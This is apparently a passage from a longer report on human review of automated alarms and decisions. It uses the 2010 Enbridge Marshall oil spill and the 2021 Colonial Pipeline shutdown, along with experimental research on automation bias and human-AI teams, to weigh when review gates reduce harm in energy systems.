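Stopping a pipeline halts the flow of oil, whereas rejecting an order on an exchange doesn't require any power station to change what it is doing at that moment. A shutdown limits a spill if the alarm is right, but it can leave a region short of fuel. In 2010, staff at the Canadian company Enbridge restarted a broken pipeline twice despite its leak alarms. In 2021, Colonial Pipeline shut down an undamaged pipeline because criminals had broken into its office computers.

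### How software notices missing oil

A common type of leak detector compares what goes into a pipeline with what comes out:

missing volume = volume pumped in − volume delivered − increase in the volume stored in the pipe

The stored volume is hard to determine because no meter can measure it directly, so the software estimates it from pressure, temperature and density. Enbridge's program did this with a physical model of the pipeline and no machine learning, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012). The program calculated the expected flow and pressure in each section and compared them with the measurements. A large enough imbalance raised an alarm, which the screen labelled as 5-minute, 20-minute or 2-hour, with the 5-minute alarm indicating the largest leak.

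Small leaks are hard to find this way. Enbridge's Line 6B carried about 11.9 million gallons of crude oil a day, or 496,000 an hour. If its meters had been accurate to within 0.5%, a leak of 2,000 gallons an hour could have been hidden by measurement error.

Starting or stopping a pipeline causes false alarms because the flow takes time to settle. For a while, more oil may enter one end than leaves the other even though nothing is leaking. The pipeline model can also be wrong. For example, if staff close a valve and nobody enters the change in the software, the model predicts a flow that can't occur.

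Vapour pockets look even more like leaks. Where the pressure falls low enough, often at the top of a hill, some of the oil turns to vapour and leaves a gap in the liquid, which engineers call column separation. When the pumps start again, the oil fills the gap instead of reaching the far end. If the gap holds 50,000 gallons and the pumps deliver 400,000 an hour, all the pumped oil seems to disappear for seven and a half minutes. The pressure rises once the gap is full. With a large rupture, it stays low however long the pumps run, so a time limit is a sensible way to tell the two apart.

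### Seventeen hours at Marshall, Michigan

Line 6B runs from Indiana to Ontario, and Enbridge controlled it from Edmonton, Alberta. It broke on 25 July 2010, as the operator was stopping the last pumps at the start of a planned ten-hour shutdown.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 July, 17:58 | The pipe breaks near Marshall; three alarms appear almost at once |
| 18:03 | A 5-minute leak alarm is on the screen; an analyst soon blames column separation |
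| 20:00–20:30 | A new shift takes over |
| 21:25 | A resident reports a strong smell to the emergency services; firefighters find no source |
| 26 July, 04:04–05:03 | Staff restart the line and pump for an hour, with repeated leak alarms |
| 07:20–07:52 | They restart it again, with more alarms |
| 10:16 | A regional manager sees no need to send anyone to look, and agrees to a third restart |
| 11:17 | A gas company worker reports oil in a creek; staff close the valves a minute later |

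The first explanation had some basis, since the alarms came during a shutdown, when pressures fluctuate anyway, and the leak alarm cleared within minutes. But it cleared because the flow had stopped, which left no imbalance to measure. The pressure at Marshall remained at zero. The operator on the next shift told investigators that nobody had mentioned the alarms.

The operator also had reason to expect a difficult restart, because an upstream pumping station was out of service for an inspection. The analyst on duty then found that the leak software had the wrong settings for that station, which made its alarms less believable. The missing oil was much harder to dismiss. Near the end of the first restart, oil was entering the line at about 396,000 gallons an hour, but the terminal in Ontario had received only 71,062 gallons since the restart began. An hour's pumping at that rate would have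 left about 80% of the oil unaccounted for. The operator told the terminal that either the line had drained during the shutdown "or else I'm leaking. One of the two."

The spill released 843,444 gallons (about 3.2 million litres) of crude oil, which soaked a wetland and reached the Kalamazoo River. Nobody died, but about 320 people reported symptoms consistent with exposure to crude oil, and the response and cleanup had cost about $767 million by October 2011. The two restarts accounted for 81% of the oil. The planned shutdown had unintentionally served as a hold, with valves closed on either side of the break, but staff restarted the pipeline without finding out why the pressure was zero.

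### Why the 10-minute rule failed

Enbridge already required operators to shut down and isolate a line if they couldn't explain abnormal pressure or flow within 10 minutes. It adopted this rule after a 1991 rupture in Minnesota, which staff mistook for column separation and faulty instruments. They pumped oil into the broken pipe for more than an hour.

If staff had followed the rule during the first restart and left the line closed, they would have pumped about 76,000 gallons into it instead of 683,000, assuming a steady rate. The total spill would have been about 72% smaller. The NTSB found several reasons why they didn't follow the rule.

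The rule applied to unexplained readings, and the analyst had supplied an explanation. Enbridge's procedures didn't make clear who had to decide whether that explanation was right. According to the analysts' flowchart, the leak software was unreliable during column separation, and the operator decided whether to start the line. But the operators and their supervisors expected the analyst to call each alarm valid or false. When the analyst called the alarm false, they took this as a judgement about the pipeline, although the analyst mainly had grounds for distrusting the software. The analyst's review covered only the alert, so nobody reviewed the decision to restart the line.

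A shift lead also used a draft procedure that let staff estimate how long the gap would take to fill and start counting the 10-minute limit only after that. The estimate was 20 minutes, but the pumps ran for 59. One operator told investigators that staff had become used to exceeding the limit because column separation often took longer to clear. The system did not stop the pumps when the time ran out, so stopping them depended on the same people who were convinced that the line was sound.

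After a shutdown for suspected column separation, field staff were supposed to check for a leak before a supervisor could allow a restart. The supervisor allowed the second restart attempt without this check. Few of the people involved had experienced a real rupture, and their training simulators didn't reproduce the leak software's alarms.

Staff had plenty of independent evidence available. The ground around Marshall was fairly flat, which made a large vapour pocket less likely, and past records showed that leak alarms on Line 6B were rare. Staff could also have phoned the local emergency services. Instead, the regional manager argued that "if it's a rupture someone's going to notice that" and said that nobody had called. Residents had been calling 911 about the smell since the previous evening, but the calls hadn't reached Enbridge.

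A better gate would stop the pumps automatically when the missing volume stayed large and the downstream pressure did not rise for 10 minutes. Engineers would have to design the stopping sequence carefully, because closing a valve against moving oil can cause a dangerous pressure surge. Only someone who had seen evidence from the site should then be able to authorise a restart, and an analyst's theory about the software would not count as evidence.

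### Later delays and the rupture rule

In 2021, a pipeline in San Pedro Bay, California, leaked for 14 hours before controllers shut it down. According to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the delay occurred because they had wrongly judged its leak alarms to be false. Eight alarms sounded before they acted. The NTSB found that the controllers lacked adequate training for abnormal conditions.

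In November 2023, an oil pipeline leaked in the Gulf of Mexico. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *NTSB says company failed to shut down oil pipeline* (2025) reports that the operator noticed pressure changes at about 18:45, but the company took nearly 13 hours to shut the line down. According to S&P Global, the data system gave no leak alert for more than 11 hours. So the detector missed the leak for hours, and the human response was also slow. PHMSA, the US pipeline safety regulator, has proposed a record fine of $9.6 million.

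A rule PHMSA adopted in 2022 requires companies to close valves as soon as practicable after identifying a rupture, and within 30 minutes at most. It mainly applies to new and extensively replaced lines at least six inches in diameter. Companies must also define the warning signs of a rupture in their procedures. One is an unexplained pressure loss of more than 10% within 15 minutes, unless the company documents why a line needs a different threshold.

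The 30-minute limit starts when the company identifies the rupture, which may be long after the pipe breaks. At Marshall, staff closed the valves about a minute after the gas worker's call, so they would have met the limit even though the pipe had broken 17 hours earlier. In a case like Marshall, the rule's warning signs are therefore more useful than its time limit, provided that staff can't dismiss them with an untested explanation. A company could also set its own time limit, starting at the first warning sign, after which the line has to stop.

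### Who notices a spill first

Shaw, Phillips and colleagues (2012), in *Leak Detection Study*, examined American pipeline releases between 1 January 2010 and 7 July 2012 for PHMSA. Before the final version came out, SEJ's *Study Finds Flaws in Pipeline Leak Detection Systems*, a summary from the Society of Environmental Journalists, gave these figures:

| Type of pipeline | Leaks that the control room identified |
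|---|---|
| Hazardous liquids, such as oil | 17% |
| Gas transmission | 16% |
| Gas distribution to homes and businesses | Less than 1% |

Members of the public were more likely than the companies' leak detection systems to identify a spill. This makes the regional manager's confidence in outside callers easier to understand, but an operator who waits for a call won't act until oil has reached somewhere people can see or smell it.

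The percentages don't measure how often leak detection software catches leaks, because some pipelines had no such software and some leaks were probably too small for it to find. A control room may also have been about to act when somebody phoned. A company deciding whether to trust its detector needs to know how many large leaks the detector caught on lines where it was working, and how quickly.

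The false-alarm rate also matters. API and AOPL (2012), two American oil and pipeline trade associations, objected that a draft of the study had no field data on false alarms or failures. They had an interest in avoiding expensive new requirements, but they were right that a detection rate means little without such data.

Enbridge's records show that in 2010, operators called the analysts about leak alarms an average of 1.6 to 4.2 times per 12-hour shift, which would be roughly 1,200 to 3,100 calls a year. One analyst said that three out of five calls in a typical shift were due to column separation. But on Line 6B, the control centre had recorded only three such alarms in the year before the rupture, none of them concerning the area around Marshall. The staff's experience of frequent false alarms came mostly from other lines, so it was a poor guide to Line 6B.

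A company that wants to replace a physical model with a learned detector should ask for the same kind of figures, the number of false alarms per line per month on pipelines in service. It should count false alarms during starts and stops separately from those during steady pumping. A detector could go six months without a false alarm during steady pumping and still raise one at every restart, when staff are most inclined to blame column separation. Running data from the company's own past restarts through the detector would reveal this before it went live.

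### Colonial shuts down 5,500 miles of pipe

Colonial's pipeline carries petrol, diesel and jet fuel from Gulf Coast refineries as far as New York Harbor and supplies about 45% of the East Coast's fuel. Just before 5:00 on 7 May 2021, an employee found a ransom note on a computer in the office network. This discovery, rather than a leak alarm or an anomaly detector, led to Colonial's decision to stop the pipeline.

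The employee told the control centre's operations supervisor, who ordered a stop. Everyone at Colonial has the authority to stop work they consider unsafe, according to *Testimony of Joseph Blount* (2021), a statement to Congress by the company's chief executive. Staff began the shutdown at about 5:55 and had confirmed by 6:10 that all 5,500 miles of pipe were shut down.

At that point, they knew somebody had encrypted office computers and claimed to have stolen data. They didn't know how the attackers had got in, how far they had gone, or whether they could reach the separate network that controls pumps and valves. Blount said the stop was meant to keep the malware out of that network, if it wasn't there already. The company also thought a physical attack was possible. Over the following days, its employees drove more than 29,000 miles inspecting the line, and others read pressure gauges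 by hand.

The lines began returning to service on the evening of 12 May, about five and a half days after the shutdown. Colonial would normally have moved about 550 million gallons in that time, at 100 million gallons a day, but it managed to run only small parts of the system, by hand. Drivers rushed to fill their tanks, and some put petrol in plastic bags. At a June 2021 hearing, one senator said that nearly 16,000 filling stations had run out of fuel (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, *Threats to Critical Infrastructure*, 2022).

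By the time of that hearing, investigators had not confirmed any evidence that the attackers had entered the control network. Blount believed they had got in through an old remote-access account that the company hadn't meant to keep in use. He told the senators it had needed only a password. The investigation was still under way, and as chief executive he had an interest in defending the shutdown. But the lack of evidence a month later doesn't mean staff could have ruled out the danger before six in the morning.

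The longer argument has been about the restart. Luczak reports in *PHMSA Issues $1MM Proposed Civil Penalty to Colonial Pipeline* that PHMSA proposed a $986,400 penalty in May 2022, alleging that Colonial's poor preparation for running and restarting the line manually had contributed to the shutdown's national effects. The law firm Vinson & Elkins, in *PHMSA Suggests Operators Should Be Prepared to Operate Sophisticated Pipelines Manually*, questioned whether it is safe to push a company into manual operation when the company would rather assess the situation first.

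Colonial probably shouldn't have had to run equipment it didn't trust, but with better preparation it might have had a safe way to run more of the line. Blount told the senators that his operations team had expected repairing the essential computers to be quicker than running the whole system by hand. He also said many of the people who knew how to run it manually had retired or were about to.

### What a late stop costs and what an early one costs

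The earlier cost model can be applied to Enbridge's decision to restart the line a second time. The company reported $13.2 million in lost revenue from the accident, and the line was out of service until September, so the loss was at most about $360,000 a day. If the restarts caused 81% of the $767 million response cost, keeping the line closed for another day would have been cheaper than restarting it whenever the chance of a rupture was above 0.06%. This leaves out refineries' losses, but the threshold would still be below 1% if a day's delay cost ten times as much in total.

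The staff couldn't have known that a spill would cost $767 million. The 1991 spill was about twice as large, but its reported cleanup cost was only $7.5 million. If the expected loss is $7.5 million, the limit rises to about 4.5%. After an hour in which most of the oil had gone missing and the pressure hadn't risen, it is hard to see how anyone could have put the chance of a rupture below that. The decision at 18:05 the previous evening was much less clear, but the line was already closed then, so checking would have cost very little.

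Colonial's decision is harder to judge. Blount said that a "one percent chance" of attackers in the control network was enough to justify the shutdown. At 1%, a stop pays for itself only if the damage it would prevent is at least 99 times its cost. If each gallon delivered late costs customers 10 cents, a one-hour stop costs about $420,000 and would have to prevent at least $41 million in damage, which is plausible for a pipeline that size. A stop of five and a half days costs $55 million and would have to prevent about $5.4 billion in damage, seven times the cost of responding to the Marshall spill.

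The real cost per gallon would have been lower at first, while filling stations still had fuel in their tanks, and higher later. That strengthens the case for stopping quickly on weak evidence, as long as the company keeps looking for better evidence and reconsiders as the cost rises. But Colonial couldn't simply reverse its decision after an hour, because it also had to restore office systems it needed to run the line safely. A company that lets any employee stop a pipeline should therefore work out in advance how to restart it, including who decides, what they need to check and which computers they can do without.

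## Whether human review improves decisions

At Marshall, the staff reviewing the alarms explained away a real leak, and in 2021 Australian reviewers wrongly accepted three of the five flagged prices that contained errors. Cases like these show that review can fail, but they are too few to show how often it does. Experiments give a better idea, as long as we keep three questions apart:

- Does the person judge better than the detector?
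- Do the two together do better than either alone?
- Does the whole gate reduce harm in operation?

A reviewer who is less accurate than the detector overall may still catch errors that the detector can't, for instance by phoning the trader. But even if a reviewer and detector perform well together in a laboratory, they won't prevent any harm if the reviewer is away when the alert arrives. Researchers have studied how well people and detectors perform together far more than whether human review prevents harm in practice.

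### Imperfect alarms and rare targets

Much of the early research concerned simple aids that were sometimes wrong. *The benefits of imperfect diagnostic automation* (Wickens and Dixon, 2007) compared the results of 20 studies. When an aid was right less than about 70% of the time, people tended to do worse with it than without it.

That figure is easy to misuse. On the invented platform's strict setting, the detector correctly classifies 99.9% of all orders, but fewer than one in 100 of its alerts concerns a harmful order. A company that required 70% precision would reject this gate even though it saves the company €570,000 a day.

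Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007), in *On the independence of compliance and reliance*, had 32 students do a tracking task while monitoring a simulated system with an imperfect aid. An aid that raised many false alarms hurt overall performance more than one that missed many faults. The false alarms made students less willing to act on an alert and less willing to trust the aid when it was silent.

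Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) examined about 500 automatic warnings telling working air traffic controllers that two aircraft were getting too close. Nearly half were false, but the researchers found no sign that controllers at centres with more false warnings ignored the true ones or responded to them later. Controllers could see both aircraft on their screens and had often acted before the warning came. A reviewer of energy orders has less information, and far more than half of the alerts may be false.

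People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people looking for objects in cluttered images missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

Trained professionals also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's ordinary screening work over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half showed cancer, they missed 12%.

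The platform's reviewers also rarely see harmful orders, which account for only 0.79% of the strict setting's alerts. If they missed 30% of those orders instead of the assumed 10%, the daily saving would fall from €570,000 to €410,000, but the gate would still be worth having.

### When people follow wrong advice

Automation bias can lead people to act on a wrong recommendation, or to overlook a problem because the program raised no alert. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked with an AI that suggested labels for data. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, or when they had a favourable view of AI. A company creates the same problem if a reviewer can release an order with one click but has to fill in a form to stop it.

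Automation bias may be weaker when people do their own jobs. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that didn't. All four tested experts on tasks that matched their work, while several of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the answer. This is mildly encouraging for control rooms, but there are too few studies to separate the effect of expertise from the effect of caring about the result.

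*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), a study with clinicians, found that withholding a program's predictions when they were uncertain reduced the harm from automation bias overall but increased the number of missed cases. An energy reviewer could make a similar mistake by assuming that the detector has cleared any order without an alert.

When nearly every alert is false, reviewers who follow the detector stop too many sound orders, which raises f in the cost model. Long experience of false alarms pushes reviewers towards releasing everything, which lowers h. A company can't know in advance which tendency its reviewers will show, so it has to measure both.

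### What the meta-analyses found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. The table gives the results as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. A positive number means the human-AI pair did better.

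| Pair compared with | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The better of the two, where people were better | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The better of the two, where the AI was better | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| The better of the two, in decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The better of the two, in creative tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

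AI clearly helped people, but on average the stronger of the two did better alone than both did together. The result depended heavily on which was stronger. In one set of experiments, people identified birds correctly 81% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. With fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached only 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI.

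This is a reason for caution about review gates, because in more than 95% of the systems, as at a review gate, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. As detectors improve, more reviewers will be less accurate than the detector, like the people judging hotel reviews, and their decisions may make the results worse.

However, in most of the decision tasks, the person and the AI each made the whole decision. A review gate divides the work between a detector that can screen 100,000 orders a day, far more than a person could read, and a reviewer who can ask a trader what the company intended. Only three of the 106 experiments assigned the person and the AI separate parts of the task in advance. In those three, the pairs did somewhat better than either alone, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

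For the platform, the fair comparison is between the gate and the alternatives without a reviewer. Under the strict setting, letting every order through costs €1,000,000 a day, and automatically stopping every flagged order costs €2,200,000, mostly because sound orders are stopped too. The assumed reviewer reduces the cost to €430,000. Even a reviewer who caught only 40% of the harmful orders, as the Australian staff did, would save €170,000 a day if they wrongly stopped no more than 5% of the sound ones. A gate can therefore meet the demanding standard that most pairs failed, provided the reviewer's error rates are anywhere near the assumed ones.

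Neither explanations nor confidence levels from the AI made a significant difference in the 2024 analysis. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, think this is because participants rarely had a chance to learn. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions in which people found out the right answer after each case. Where people received explanations but no such feedback, the human and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (−0.31). Where people received both explanations and feedback, the combination tended to do better (+0.30), though the uncertainty range included a small loss. None of the experiments varied the feedback, so other differences between them could explain the result.

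A trading company could test this cheaply by telling reviewers each week how the orders they reviewed had turned out. Reviewers would still get little feedback on their worst mistakes, because a reviewer on the strict setting releases a harmful order only about once every 12 days.

For a while, the losses from combining people and AI seemed to be disappearing. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the 2024 analysis found no overall gain or loss among experiments from 2022 and 2023. The newest synthesis, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), is less encouraging. It used AI agents to search the literature and combine 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. People did better with AI than without it (+0.53), but human-AI pairs again did worse than the better of the two alone (−0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 of the results because most experiments hadn't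 tested the AI alone.

Pairs did better when they divided the work. This finding is exploratory, but it supports how a gate is arranged. Vaccaro and colleagues checked only small samples of the agents' work by hand. They also excluded simple classifiers and rule-based aids, which include many of the detectors in energy markets. The 2024 analysis covered mostly older kinds of AI, so it is probably the better guide to those detectors.

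### Control-room experiments with students

Experiments in simulated control rooms come closer to the work of holding or releasing a command. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, recruited 92 people, mostly master's students in chemical engineering, to run a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde. The analysis covered 87 of them. Amazu and colleagues' *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces* (2024) sets out the design. The plant had 80 alarms, and the participants worked in four groups:

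- The first had plain alarms and paper procedures.
- The second had alarms coloured by priority.
- The third also had its procedures on screen.
- The fourth also had an AI that detected the fault early, described the likely consequences and gave a short list of steps suited to the plant's current state.

Each participant dealt with three faults. In the first, the automatic pressure control of a methanol tank failed, and they had to adjust the flow of nitrogen by hand. In the second, the main nitrogen supply failed, and they had to switch to a backup that started slowly. In the third, the reactor was at risk of overheating while many alarms went off. They had to keep it safe for 18 minutes, by which time a colleague in the field was assumed to have fixed the fault.

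The table compares the AI group with the group that had the same alarms and on-screen procedures but no AI.

| | Pressure control fails | Nitrogen supply fails | Reactor overheats, with an alarm flood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaction time | Faster | Faster | No significant difference |
| Recovery time | Faster | Faster | Not applicable |
| Accuracy of the adjustment | No significant difference | Better | No significant difference |
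| Number of alarms | Fewer | Fewer | No significant difference |
| Severity of the outcome | No significant difference | Less severe | No significant difference |
| Share of participants who failed | No significant difference | No significant difference | No significant difference |

The AI made people faster on the two simpler faults but gave little help in the alarm flood, where an operator needs help most. It didn't significantly reduce outright failures on any of the faults, but the experiment was too small to rule out an effect. With 21 people in each group, the share who failed would have had to fall from, say, 50% to about 12% for the experiment to have a good chance of detecting the change.

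Colouring the alarms by priority, a much simpler aid, seemed to help in the flood. The group with coloured alarms failed less often than the group with plain ones, but its adjustments were less accurate. Chance would produce a difference in failures that large about 3% of the time. But the researchers made about 30 comparisons between the two groups, so one or two such results would be unsurprising even if the colours did nothing.

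In *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024) used the same simulator to compare two groups, 47 people in all, one with the AI and one without. The group with the AI worked faster and reported a lower workload, but both groups recovered the plant about equally well. The AI combined a model built from expert knowledge with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error.

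The AI's effect on situational awareness, meaning how well people understood what was happening in the plant, is less clear. The published paper's abstract reports that the AI increased it, but the introduction warns that the AI could reduce it. The preprint, *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024), reports lower awareness scores in the AI group, which seems to support the warning over the abstract. Eye tracking showed that people with the AI looked mainly at its suggestion and less at the written procedure, which may explain the lower scores. Someone reviewing an energy alert might similarly read the detector's explanation without looking at the smart-meter reading beside it.

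Abbas and colleagues treated the AI's recommendations as the best possible actions, so their experiment had no AI error rate to report and can't show whether people would have noticed bad advice. But catching the AI's mistakes is the main reason for having a reviewer. An operator who follows correct advice quickly makes good use of the AI, but may also be quicker to carry out a harmful command.

Their paper also describes a 2012 experiment by Hsieh and colleagues on a program that helped identify the right procedure for an abnormal event at a nuclear plant. With the program, the 32 graduate students made 25% fewer errors and took 25% less time to decide, and their accuracy rose by 18%. The benefit was large, but students who know a plant only from a short course have more to gain from such help than experienced operators.

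### Experts in a nuclear simulator

Researchers disagree about whether findings from students on the lumberjack effect apply to experienced operators at all. In this effect, more automation makes routine work easier, but people perform worse when the automation fails. The name comes from the idea that taller trees fall harder. A meta-analysis of 18 studies supported the effect, though hardly any of the studies involved real operators doing complex work.

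In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested the effect with expert operators doing realistic tasks in a full nuclear simulator and didn't find the trade-off. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the experiment hadn't tested the effect properly. In an earlier exchange, Jamieson and Skraaning had questioned how well such general models predict anything. After twenty years of realistic simulator studies, they preferred to build prototypes and test them in complex settings.

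An energy company can't settle whether human review improves decisions in general, but it can avoid depending on the answer by testing its own operators with a detector that fails. *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (Ohio State News, 2025) reports a similar recommendation from researchers, who want organisations to test people and algorithms together when the algorithm performs well, moderately and badly.

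For a review gate, the test could use 60 orders, half of them harmful. Each reviewer would see 20 with a correct explanation from the detector, 20 with none and 20 with a misleading one, and the company would vary which orders got which type of explanation between reviewers. If reviewers stopped 90% of the harmful orders with correct explanations but only 50% of those with misleading ones, the company would know how much a faulty detector could weaken their review. Hit rates would be lower in real work, where harmful orders are much rarer, but the comparison would still be useful.

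Such tests needn't be very expensive. In 2012, the NRC sponsored a project to buy a low-cost simulator to measure how people perform in control rooms. A market regulator could do the same with a copy of a trading screen.

### The case against requiring oversight

Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) that a rule requiring human review may do harm if people are often poor at correcting programs. Of the 41 policy documents he draws on, some restrict decisions made solely by machines, some require that people keep their discretion, and some call for "meaningful" human input without defining the term.

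Green first objects that the evidence doesn't support these policies. People often override an algorithm when it is right and follow it when it is wrong. London police officers using live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. Judges in several American jurisdictions regularly overrode recommendations to release defendants, which raised detention rates. Training people and telling them to verify the output reduced automation bias but didn't eliminate it.

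The second objection is that a review requirement reassures the public that a flawed system is safe and lets managers blame the reviewer when something goes wrong. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy investigators, despite saying that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

A trading company could easily blame a reviewer for problems its managers created. Suppose the managers buy a poor detector, give one reviewer 20 seconds per alert and tell the regulator that a person checks every flagged order. When a harmful order gets through, they can discipline the reviewer and leave the alert threshold as it is. The managers should be responsible for the results because they set the threshold, the time limit and the number of staff.

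Green's evidence on accuracy applies less well to energy alerts. Much of it comes from policing, courts and laboratory predictions, where the right answer often can't be known at the time or the person has little information that the program lacks. An energy reviewer can sometimes find out whether an alert is correct with one phone call. That advantage disappears if nobody answers the phone or if the reviewer sees only the data that caused the detector's error.

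Green proposes that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to justify its use and show by experiment that people can oversee it, first with laypeople and then with the staff who will do the job. Until there is such evidence, Green would assume that oversight doesn't work. The public or an elected body would review the agency's case, and the agency would have to monitor the staff's decisions after adoption. A public vote on a trading company's detector would be excessive, but a regulator could reasonably ask to see the experimental results.

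Green also suggests relying mainly on the program when it is trustworthy and the decision requires little discretion. A volume limit or a protective relay fits that description. Deciding whether to release a breaker command while a crew may be on the line requires much more judgement, so it is a better use of a reviewer's time.

### Conditions for effective oversight

Defenders of human oversight accept much of this criticism. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that people often miss errors and can introduce new ones. They also warn that badly designed oversight gives people responsibility without the power to prevent harm. They respond by specifying the conditions oversight needs in order to work. They judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe, a much stricter test than whether a person clicked a button.

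The table applies their five conditions to a review gate and compares them with the research described so far.

| Condition | At a review gate | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The right information is available | The reviewer gets a reading that the detector's fault can't affect | Software simulation only: separate meters sharply cut unsafe approvals under attack in Xia's test |
| People notice it | The alert that matters stands out | One student experiment: fewer failures in an alarm flood with coloured priorities |
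| People interpret it correctly | Reviewers learn how past orders turned out, or judge before seeing the verdict | Mixed: feedback is promising but only correlational; judging first helped student teachers but not people matching faces |
| People are able to act | The reviewer has the skill, authority and willingness to stop the item | Mainly accident reports, such as the one on Marshall |
| The intervention is feasible | There is enough time, and stopping takes little effort | Partly tested: timings of nuclear crews in simulators, and the experiment with 2,784 people |

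Researchers have tested parts of several conditions, usually one at a time and with people who don't do the job. None of the experiments tested all five together with working energy staff. The fourth condition has the weakest evidence and is hard to fix with software. A reviewer may know that an order looks wrong and still release it because the trader is senior and the auction closes in two minutes.

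Gaube and colleagues turned their framework into a template and filled it in for hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. The hiring example revealed a risk that each of two overseers would leave responsibility to the other. These examples show that filling in the template can uncover problems, but not that organisations using it suffer less harm.

The framework also counts engineers who look for patterns over weeks and compliance staff who can force changes as overseers, alongside the person who reviews single outputs. At a gate, overseers include whoever audits the unflagged orders.

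Both sides agree that a person's presence isn't enough, and both want evidence from the actual task. They differ mainly on what to do while that evidence is missing. For an energy company, the answer should depend on the default. If nobody has tested the reviewers, the company can still rely on a volume limit, but it shouldn't loosen that limit just because a person is watching.

### Evidence from working infrastructure

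*A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes AI decision support in grid control rooms as "still in its infancy". One of the first tools in use is GridOptions, which offers operators several plans for relieving congestion on the high-voltage grid. The operators choose a plan and carry it out themselves, so a bad suggestion has no effect unless an operator accepts it. Viebahn and colleagues (2025) evaluated the experience of using the tool. *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support* (Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos, 2026) continues this work with the grid operator TenneT, but it is a design project and does not test outcomes.

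*DB InfraGO's Automated Dispatching Assistant ADA-PMB* (2025) describes a comparable case on German railways, where a program recommends how to resolve conflicts between trains. The dispatcher reads the recommendation in a separate window and looks up the trains in the main control system. If the recommendation seems reasonable, the dispatcher phones the person who sets the signals. A planned version would let both people accept or reject the recommendation on screen, giving each a chance to stop a mistake.

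Neither these evaluations nor the simulator experiments measured how much harm human review had prevented on a working grid, pipeline or market, but their measurements have narrower uses. Response times help a company set a time limit and decide how many reviewers it needs. Workload scores may show that reviewers are nearly overloaded. Accuracy results can supply the reviewer's hit rate and false-alarm rate for the cost model, but only if the experiment included bad advice and rare errors. User satisfaction shows whether people are likely to use a tool, though they may well like one that misleads them.

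Comparing a company's losses before and after it installs a gate would be more convincing, but serious errors are too rare for this to work quickly. If a gate halves the number of harmful orders reaching the market from four a year to two, the company would need about 11 years of records from before the change and 11 from after to have a good chance of distinguishing the improvement from luck. By then, the market, the detector and most of the reviewers would have changed. A dozen similar companies could get an answer by pooling one year of records from each company before the change and one year after, if they all defined a harmful order in the same way.

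An exchange could get some evidence sooner by calculating what each stopped order would have done. Suppose a reviewer stops the 200 MW offer that should have been 20 MW. The next day, the exchange reruns the auction with the wrong order included, and the price for one hour falls from €40 to €31 per megawatt-hour. If the imbalance price was €100, the company would have lost €69 on each of the 180 megawatt-hours it couldn't deliver, or €12,420 in total. If other trade in the area that hour came to 5,000 megawatt-hours, buyers would also have paid the other sellers €45,000 less.

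The exchange would have to subtract the cost of every sound order that reviewers wrongly stopped, which it can estimate in the same way. It should also report transfers between buyers and sellers separately from the company's loss, because adding them would exaggerate the savings from review. The estimate would be less reliable for very large errors, because people change what they produce and consume after a price like Finland's −€500, and a rerun of the auction can't predict those changes.
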